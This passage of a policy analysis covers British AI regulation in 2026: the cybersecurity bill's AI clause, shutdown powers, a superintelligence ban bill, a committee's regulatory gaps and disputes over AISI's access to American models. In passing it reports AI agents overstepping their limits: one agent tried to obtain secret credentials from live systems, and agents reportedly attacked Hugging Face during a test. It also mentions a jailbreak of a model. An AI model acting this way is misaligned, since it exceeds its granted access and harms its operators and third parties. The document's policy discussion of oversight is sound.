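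In a July debate, parliamentarians complained that the cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it", as Howse (2026) reports in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament identifies more specific faults. The bill would not require anyone to share information about incidents with AISI, which needs it to recognise patterns in the threats. It would also let ministers leave up to five years between reports on how the law was working, a long time given how quickly AI capabilities are improving.

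The government began to respond on 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke at Imperial College London. He announced that ministers would use frontier AI to search government systems for weaknesses before attackers found them. Officials had already found more than 400 software flaws this way at internal events, and a monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He said AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, which is responsible for cybersecurity policy, would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. He also promised amendments to the cybersecurity bill to deal with loss of control over AI.

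These are mostly improvements to the state's own defences. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans put no obligation on developers. She also pointed out how tentative they were, telling ITPro that the government would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses.

A week later the government did table an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and set the details later in secondary legislation (rules they make under powers in an Act).

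The clause may reach further than the rest of the bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article published five days after the government tabled the clause, Smith (2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, Britain would have its first legal route to examining a frontier developer's model without the developer's agreement, and Polo's criticism would need qualifying.

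A later account suggests a narrower power. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The two descriptions are compatible, because gathering information could include inspecting the company that built the agent. But the power would only let the government investigate after something had gone wrong. It would not give AISI routine access to new models or oblige developers to test them.

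It is unclear even which incidents would trigger the clause. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had, which is a problem if companies deploy agents without monitoring them. One of his own company's agents tried to obtain secret credentials from its live systems before the company's defences stopped it. The bill would leave reporting such a near miss voluntary, although near misses can reveal a fault before it does any damage.

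The House of Lords added the AI clause to the bill. MPs debated the bill again in late November. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still promising to pass it, so it had not yet become law.

### The emergency shutdown power

Some parliamentarians also wanted ministers to be able to switch off a dangerous AI system. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the cybersecurity bill that would have given them this power (Sobel, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). A minister could have used it with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a failure of important networks. The amendment covered people using AI to attack as well as agents out of control, because it did not require the AI to be acting autonomously.

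Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers, which the press called a "kill switch". The powers would have let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing the same systems abroad. This is a sound objection to treating a British switch as protection against AI in general, but a weaker one to the amendments, which dealt with emergencies. If an agent running in a British data centre were attacking the electricity grid, shutting down the data centre could stop the attack even if copies of the model existed elsewhere.

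In practice, an operator might not be able to obey the order safely. According to written evidence on the bill, its framework for shutting down compromised AI systems was inadequate. A hospital or power company that has built an AI system into its work needs a way to keep running without it, which a minister's power to order a shutdown would not provide.

### Calls for a wider AI law

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in response to what it called the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights" by AI. Commenting on the report, Sobel said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose", according to Mondaq. If so, copying the EU AI Act would not be enough.

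Lord Holmes had proposed a broad law in 2023. His private member's bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). Like the previous government's white paper, the bill relies on principles such as safety, fairness and accountability, but it would give them legal force. It would help the rejected job applicant in the officials' recruitment example more than it would help AISI get access to unreleased models.

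Ministers can already make regulations on AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but they had not used this power by mid-October, according to Rough. The power is aimed particularly at harm from illegal AI-generated content, so it is a poor basis for rules on AI agents that escape from tests.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. The campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

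ControlAI's published draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, because it is hard to measure how far an AI system surpasses people. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing such a system intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, as would deploying or operating one.

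This definition covers what people fear about superintelligence, but a developer could not safely test whether a new model meets it. The draft therefore also controls what it calls precursors:

- resources, chiefly the computing power used for AI, whose main suppliers would have to record who their customers are and how much they use;
- skills, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction;
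- accelerants, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, starting with the automation of AI research itself.

The draft would make it a crime to intentionally pursue automated AI research. Research counts as automated if an AI system shapes its aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A developer could continue if its staff approved each stage, but would be breaking the law if it let agents plan and run a project. The offence could affect frontier companies soon. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development.

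The rules on skills could also affect current models. If a company's work meaningfully improved a model's ability to hack independently, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. AISI has found large improvements in hacking ability from one model to the next, so the presumption could apply to many ordinary releases. Some of those improvements also help defenders find and repair flaws.

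The maximum sentence for an individual would be life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion, compared with £300 million under the AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent. Courts would also have to confiscate the model and the equipment used to build it, and in most cases order their destruction.

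The main weakness of a national ban is that most frontier developers work elsewhere, so OpenAI or Anthropic could carry on in California. Sobel's supporters accept this and want an international agreement as well. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government had already declined to support the bill.

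The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, for 13 November, but the debate probably did not take place. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule often run out of time, because the Commons reaches them only after other private members' bills on a Friday. On 19 November Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

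Lake called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but a backbench debate cannot create any. The debate showed that support for such rules extended beyond Sobel's bill. It came a day after a Commons committee published a much more detailed plan.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its first hearing on AI safety on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

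The companies assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they used different safety thresholds and that each judged its own compliance. Former staff described commercial pressure, contract terms and financial penalties that could discourage people from speaking up. The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November.

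The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British protection. To fill them, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the proposed powers. The comparison below gives the British position as of 4 December 2026. Its last column covers the AI Act's duties for the most capable models and, where relevant, the Code of Practice.

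| Gap | British position | Committee's remedy | Matching EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harms and risk limits | Companies set their own limits | Ministers set them, using AISI's evidence | Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, but choose their own limits under the Code |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Legal powers to obtain access | The AI Office can demand access |
| Independent checks on safety claims | AISI tests some models by agreement | Regulator can require independent verification | The Act requires evaluation; the Code usually adds outside evaluators |
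| Training, internal use and containment | No specific duty | Regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | Providers must reduce risks from development and secure the model |
| Safety evidence before release | Voluntary company reports | Compulsory assessment with independent scrutiny | Providers must evaluate models; Code signatories send a report to the AI Office |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on developers | Compulsory for incidents and near misses | Compulsory for serious incidents |
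| Power to stop a system | No dedicated power | Regulator can delay or ban deployment and suspend services | The Commission can restrict sales or order a withdrawal or recall |
| Releases that cannot be reversed | No specific safeguard | Stronger safeguards for such releases | No separate duty, but the systemic-risk duties cover open models |
| Liability and redress | General law, often unclear along the supply chain | Clear liability and routes to redress | No compensation scheme in the Act |
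| Whistleblowers | General employment law | Protected channels for AI workers | EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the Act |

The committee's plan would give Britain roughly the same access to models that the EU already has. Securing that access was also the main purpose of the short bill that Labour ministers reportedly considered in 2024. The plan would go further than that bill on most of the other gaps, and further than the EU on several of them.

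### Where the committee would go beyond EU law

The committee's proposal differs most from the AI Act in its control over models before release. The AI Act requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, but the Commission's strongest powers concern the model's sale. A power to remove a product from the market would have been little help when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee's proposed regulator could pause training or testing.

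The regulator could reliably pause training only in Britain. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models and are outside British jurisdiction. If a Californian company ignored an order to pause training, the regulator's main remedy would be to keep the resulting model off the British market. The power would matter most for companies that train models in Britain, such as Google DeepMind.

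The committee also wants ministers, rather than companies, to set limits on acceptable risk and answer to Parliament for them, with AISI supplying the evidence and the regulator enforcing the limits. The EU's Code of Practice leaves those decisions to companies. The committee's approach makes it clearer who is to blame for a bad decision, but ministers would have to decide, for example, how much help a model may give someone trying to make a biological weapon. AISI can measure that help, but its measurements cannot determine how much is acceptable.

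Two further proposals respond to weaknesses in the EU system. The AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The committee would extend this requirement to near misses, so that other developers could learn when an agent had almost escaped. It would also require a new assessment whenever a model's capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, which matters because companies often improve models after release.

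Openly released models are harder to regulate because no regulator can recall every copy once people have downloaded them, so any protection has to come before release. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap and easy to adopt. British duties could deter a British company from releasing a dangerous model, but they would do little to stop a Chinese company from releasing one with the same capability.

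In other respects the committee proposes less than the EU already requires. The AI Act's documentation duties cover many models below the frontier, and the ten gaps include nothing like its rules on copyright and training data. The committee would apply its main duties to "designated" high-risk systems, so their reach would depend on which systems were designated. The EU's compute threshold is crude, but companies can plan around it.

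The EU's rules are already in force. The next session of Parliament is not due to open before late 2027, so a bill introduced in that session would probably not become law until 2028. The committee could have asked for a bill in the current session, which would have better suited the urgency of its evidence.

Business groups may object to the cost. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, responding to Narayan's October plans, warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". But the committee argues that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

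That figure is the top of a wide range. The OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the committee's total is based on the higher number. The lower one would make the economy only about £120 billion larger. Both figures also measure the benefits of AI as a whole, not how much of that growth depends on regulation or how much a regulator might cost.

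### Public opinion and the government's response

Polls suggest the public would accept rules at least as strict as the committee's. In YouGov figures published by City AM in September 2025, 96 per cent of respondents supported audits of powerful systems and 90 per cent wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models. Neither the AI Act nor the committee's plan requires that approval for every frontier model. Nearly four in five respondents wanted a British AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted AISI to have legal powers.

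City AM does not give the sample size, the wording of the questions or the name of the sponsor, so the figures deserve some caution. Holmes cites 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found higher support on a similar question, with 89 per cent in favour of an independent regulator. The difference could come from the wording or the sample. Both polls still point to a clear majority for a regulator, although neither shows how much people care about the issue when they vote.

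The government had not formally responded to the committee by early December, but Burnham discussed the subject of its report with MPs on 30 November. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked him about the danger of losing control as companies use AI to improve AI. Burnham read from AISI's letter and called the moment "the start of a new conversation about AI". Byrne later wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles.

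Burnham wanted developers to disclose risks to governments and the public, report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. These requests match three of the ten gaps the committee identified. But the committee wanted a regulator to enforce them, while Burnham asked companies to cooperate and planned to seek an international agreement.

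The committee had warned ministers against waiting for such an agreement before acting at home. It asked them to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, with a timetable and the names of the ministers responsible. Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so a formal answer on the proposed bill was not due until January 2027.

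## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

While MPs and ministers debated whether AISI needed legal powers, the Trump administration's actions showed that AISI's existing access to American models had little protection. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign users from two new Anthropic models. In September Anthropic released a third model without letting AISI test it, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

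### How voluntary access works

AISI negotiates its own agreements with developers. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft agreed to work with it on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and made a similar agreement with CAISI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for AI policy at Microsoft, said such tests need national security expertise that only government bodies have. Developers therefore get testing they could not easily buy elsewhere, which helps explain why they cooperate without a legal duty.

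The developer normally supplies the model before release. According to Eastern Eye, AISI's researchers remove many of the public versions' restrictions to see what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. The developer decides how long the testers get and what to do about their findings. Across the industry, outside evaluators have usually had between less than a week and more than 20 working days with a model before its release, and sometimes no time at all.

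Early access lets the UK government warn people before a dangerous capability spreads. About a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the government wrote to business leaders about the threat, citing AISI's test results. Without those tests, it would have had to rely on Anthropic's account.

AISI has no legal right to access American models. When an MP asked in July 2025 about giving it statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, repeated the case for regulating most AI at the point of use.

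Two agreements between the British and American governments support the arrangement, but neither guarantees access. In a memorandum signed on 1 April 2024, the governments agreed that their AI institutes would develop common testing methods, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. That November, the British institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The memorandum made such cooperation easier, but it was not binding and no developer signed it.

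The Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It called for AISI and CAISI to work together on measuring and understanding the most advanced models. The deal was not legally binding, and the United States suspended it in December 2025, reportedly out of frustration with Britain over food standards, taxes on technology companies and other trade issues. AISI still received Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its access evidently depended more on Anthropic than on the deal.

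### The June shut-off

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive, which covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

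The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that an Amazon researcher had found in Fable 5. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials feared attackers could use it, while Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which governments designed for goods and technical information that cross borders. Reddie points out that these controls fit AI models badly, because the model stays on computers in the United States while foreign customers use it over the internet.

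Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mondaq's *Government Restrictions On Access To AI* notes that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

AISI had already tested both models before their release, but the directive's wording would have covered AISI's British staff as well as other foreigners. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warned that British technology companies that build their products on American models would fall behind if such restrictions became frequent.

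When the House of Lords discussed the shut-off on 16 June, one peer claimed that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including a route to instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The peer asked whether AISI should have the power to delay or prevent such a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models and said the government had advised companies on the risks, but maintained that sector regulators were best placed to regulate AI, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. If the first peer was right, British testers found serious weaknesses but could only report them, while the US government, according to another peer, gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models.

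### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to what it called "a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release.

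AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", so the company had not singled AISI out. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a passage quoted by Mint, he said AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that marked jumps in capability across the industry.

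The published passages of the letter confirm that AISI missed one model from one company, but do not establish why. According to ITPro, British officials told the Financial Times that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Others in Britain feared that Washington would become the only government able to review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

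On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

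An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The evidence for the request is fairly good because it comes from sources in both governments, but nobody had confirmed it on the record. Some later accounts called it an order. Unlike a request, an order from the White House would need a legal basis.

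The American official also said that reviewing new frontier models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra before their release, which is consistent with this claim if American agencies had finished with each model before AISI received it. The Astra test might have taken place before the White House made its request, so it does not show that AISI's access was unaffected in late September.

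Even a request that AISI test models after American agencies could prevent useful testing. Trump's June order invited developers to submit their models up to 30 days before release. If American agencies used 20 of those days, AISI would have 10, and if they used all 30, AISI would start on release day. The Trump administration had not published its review framework, so outsiders could not tell how long a review might take.

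It is also unclear how many models AISI missed. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro reported that AISI had faced two unwelcome decisions in a month, but neither company told ITPro whether AISI had tested these models. The British government said only that AISI "continues to work closely" with both companies and with the US government. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

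### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan for the reversal.

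In his speech at Imperial College London the following day, Narayan said AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including at the United Nations and at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the talks were meant to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that AISI had lost access.

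Argon was the only model he named, and it is weak evidence that Washington had changed its position. Google makes Argon, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had already released the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts on 30 September, after voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. AISI was therefore testing Argon before its general release, but not necessarily before those experts had access.

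Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters he was "very confident" that it "will be able to test the latest generation of models", which suggests the institute might not yet have had all of them. Reports of the request's reversal came seventeen days after reports of the request, but neither government has said when any wider loss of access began or ended.

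### How goodwill gives Washington a veto

Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, reported that the companies had to choose between withholding their models from AISI and risking the displeasure of Trump's White House. AISI can offer a developer expert testing and some public credibility, but it cannot penalize one that declines. The US government can restrict a developer's exports. After it effectively took two of Anthropic's newest products off the market in June, even its informal requests carried weight.

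Voluntary access therefore depends on both the developer and its home government. AISI can lose access to a model through no fault of its own because the US government objects, and Britain's agreements with the United States do not commit either side to preventing this.

The American government has a legitimate interest in who receives these models. Sharing them more widely can create more chances for theft, and officials may want to repair American systems before others learn how a model could attack those systems. But according to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from AISI removes one way it could leak, but a hostile state could still steal it from the developer.

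Britain also has some influence. AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, and its findings help American developers fix their products, so the United States also loses out when AISI cannot test a model. This influence may have contributed to the reversal, although neither government explained it.

In the longer term, the British government aims to reduce its dependence by building up the country's own industry. The minister told the Lords in June that it was investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in AI hardware, aiming to control technologies that other countries could not do without. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, also wanted it to train a British model, at a cost of "millions of pounds, not billions".

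A British model could keep public services running if the United States cut off access to its models again, though one built so cheaply would probably be well behind the frontier. It would not help AISI examine American models. Hardware might give Britain the leverage to do that, but only if Britain produced something that American developers needed. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, a Commons committee that examined the problem wanted the government to decide where Britain must own a capability and where access through partners is enough. Britain will need that access to test frontier models for as long as its partners build most of them.

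### What an access law could change

A legal right to test models would have helped Britain most in September. If Parliament had required companies that sell frontier models in Britain to let AISI test each new one before its release there, with fines for refusing, OpenAI could have told the White House that holding a model back from AISI would delay its British launch or break British law. The White House could still have insisted, but it would probably have had to issue a formal order and defend it publicly, perhaps in court. Without such a law, the companies could follow the request without legal penalty.

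The same law would have been much less useful against the June directive. When American law forbids a company to share a model and British law requires it to, the company must break one law. A developer with its headquarters, staff and computers in California would almost certainly obey the American government. Britain could fine the company or ban the model, but AISI still could not test it, and British customers would lose a product.

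Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a duty that applies only to models on the British market would not have covered it. Parliament could instead require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test all its most capable models, including those it keeps in the United States. This would close the gap, but it would also give developers a reason to leave the British market and the US government a reason to object. Google DeepMind would find it harder to avoid such a law because it is based in London.

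On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". An access law would make it harder for Washington to block AISI quietly, but could not guarantee that AISI received every model.

### The EU's market lever

The EU can already demand access to a model, and its larger market makes its penalties a more serious threat than British ones would be. A developer that left the EU would lose a market of about 450 million people, compared with about 69 million in Britain. Once a developer sells a model in the EU, an American request also does not release it from its duties there.

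The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act cover only models on the EU market. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe but, as Mythos 5.1 showed, it cannot make the United States let one in. If, as de Zoete wrote, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released, the AI Office did not have it either, a month after the Commission gained those powers. The June shut-off also affected the EU. Dutch MPs asked their government about it within days, and *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* (Aerdts, 2026), a minister's reply, confirmed that the government knew of the reports.

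## Britain's refusal to align with the EU AI Act

The fear of losing American models also came up in Britain's dealings with Brussels. On 13 November 2026, a month after the White House reportedly lifted its request, Bloomberg reported that the British government did not intend to align with the EU AI Act and would not accept EU AI rules as a condition of better relations with the EU. According to European Pravda, which relayed the report, the government said its approach would keep following British priorities, with an emphasis on public safety and economic growth.

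One British official, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the United States might retaliate if Britain adopted the EU's rules. President Trump could, for example, stop AISI from testing models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One official's fear does not show that Washington had threatened to retaliate, but the fear was reasonable, because only seven weeks earlier the White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold models back. Ministers also had a lot to lose. IBTimes UK reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers.

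The position was not new. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain could look at the EU and American approaches and "choose the one that we think is in our best interest", according to NBC Los Angeles' *The UK wants to do its ‘own thing’ on AI regulation*. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* (2026) reports that by May 2026 ministers in the technology department had spent months resisting proposals for closer alignment on AI. The gap with the EU is still mostly passive divergence, but after the November statement ministers could no longer attribute it to delay.

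### Where Britain does follow EU rules

Britain was meanwhile agreeing to follow EU rules in other sectors through dynamic alignment, a commitment to update domestic rules to match EU rules as those change. The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill, but Jones notes that it included a European Partnership Bill on alignment with the EU. Britain was then negotiating with the EU on food and plant health and on carbon trading, according to the UK Government's *Joint statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee* (2026).

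Both sets of talks had concluded by the UK-EU summit in Brussels on 20 November. The food and plant agreement will remove most certificates and checks on those goods from March 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* (2026). The carbon agreement, also planned for 2028, would exempt British exporters from the EU's carbon charge on imports. The two sides also aim to finish talks in 2027 on British participation in the EU's electricity market, according to SteelOrbis' *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation* (2026).

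These agreements all deal with costs or barriers in cross-border trade. A food exporter that no longer needs a certificate saves money on every consignment. AI software does not undergo border inspections, so alignment with the AI Act would bring its supplier no comparable saving.

Ministers treated financial services like AI. Two days before the AI report, Bloomberg's *Burnham Rejects EU Financial Rules Showing Brexit Reset’s Limits* described alignment in that sector as a red line for British officials. The industry's lobby groups also opposed alignment, arguing that British regulators needed to be able to act quickly. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had said in March that alignment would be the rule, with exceptions for strategically important sectors, and had singled out AI for its economic potential, according to Menon's *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*.

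### The planned digital partnership

The summit produced a plan to cooperate on AI without common rules. In their joint statement, the two sides committed to launching a digital partnership, which they expect to do early in 2027. The partnership "could cover" subjects including "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety", according to the paragraph quoted in techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, but this wording does not commit the two sides to including AI safety.

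*UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the statement also says the two sides will work together on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". The phrase protects both sides. The EU can change the AI Act without consulting Britain, and Britain does not have to copy the change.

AISI and the EU's AI Office have an obvious basis for cooperation, since AISI has testing experience and the AI Office has legal powers. They could develop tests together and warn each other about dangerous capabilities. The statement does not resolve how they would share a company's confidential information, which would be harder because the AI Act restricts what the AI Office may disclose and AISI depends on developers' trust.

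Britain accepted something closer to alignment elsewhere in the statement. Where the two sides agree to cooperate on a supply chain, Britain would "ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures". The listed supply chains include emerging technologies, according to techUK. This commitment concerns economic security and does not extend the AI Act to Britain, but a week after refusing the Act, ministers were willing to match EU results in parts of the technology sector.

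Britain also wanted "trusted access" for its companies in return, according to Fakti.bg's *Britain wants privileged access to EU AI market*, which relays a report in the Telegraph. The EU is preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act that could favour European suppliers when public bodies buy data centre services, software or chatbot subscriptions. techUK, which represents technology companies in Britain, estimates that the proposed law could wipe out nearly half of Britain's projected economic growth over five years. That estimate is strikingly high, and techUK's members stand to lose contracts, but even a much smaller loss would give the EU some leverage if it asked Britain to follow its AI rules in exchange for access.

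### How EU rules reach British companies

The AI Act already applies to many British businesses. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* explains that it covers companies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they are located. A British company falls under the Act if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use what the system produces. Mondaq's *AI Governance At A Crossroads* (2026) is therefore too broad when it warns that a company is likely to be caught "if your AI touches EU citizens". A Spanish citizen who uses a British tool in Leeds does not bring its supplier under the Act.

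If the British supplier of recruitment software in the government's hypothetical case sells its tool to an employer in Dublin, it will have to meet the Act's duties on high-risk systems from December 2027. It could keep a less thoroughly checked version for British customers, but maintaining two products costs money, so it might well sell the better one in both places. A competitor that sells only in Britain could ignore the Act.

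Frontier developers have a strong reason to use one process everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" to describe how companies adopt EU standards worldwide because separate versions for each market would cost more. This applies well to the Act's duties on models, since training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive. A company that has tested a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in the EU also does not need to repeat the tests for the UK.

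The effect is limited because some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters on its answers or checks on who may use it, and a company can set these differently in each country. A company could also launch a model in Britain but not in the EU. The size of the effect is hard to measure because most leading developers had promised similar testing at the Seoul summit, before EU law required it.

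Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects that Britain had not strengthened its AI legislation because of a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments reluctant to regulate too. If so, EU law could lead Anthropic to follow EU procedures for a model it sells in Britain, even while the British government avoids requiring them for fear of upsetting Washington.

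### Northern Ireland's partial exception

Parts of the AI Act are law in Northern Ireland. Under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement between Britain and the EU on trade there, Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods so that the border with Ireland can stay open. An annex lists these EU laws. When the EU amends a listed law, the change normally applies automatically, although members of the Northern Ireland Assembly can ask the British government to block it through the Stormont Brake. A new law applies only if Britain and the EU agree in their Joint Committee to add it.

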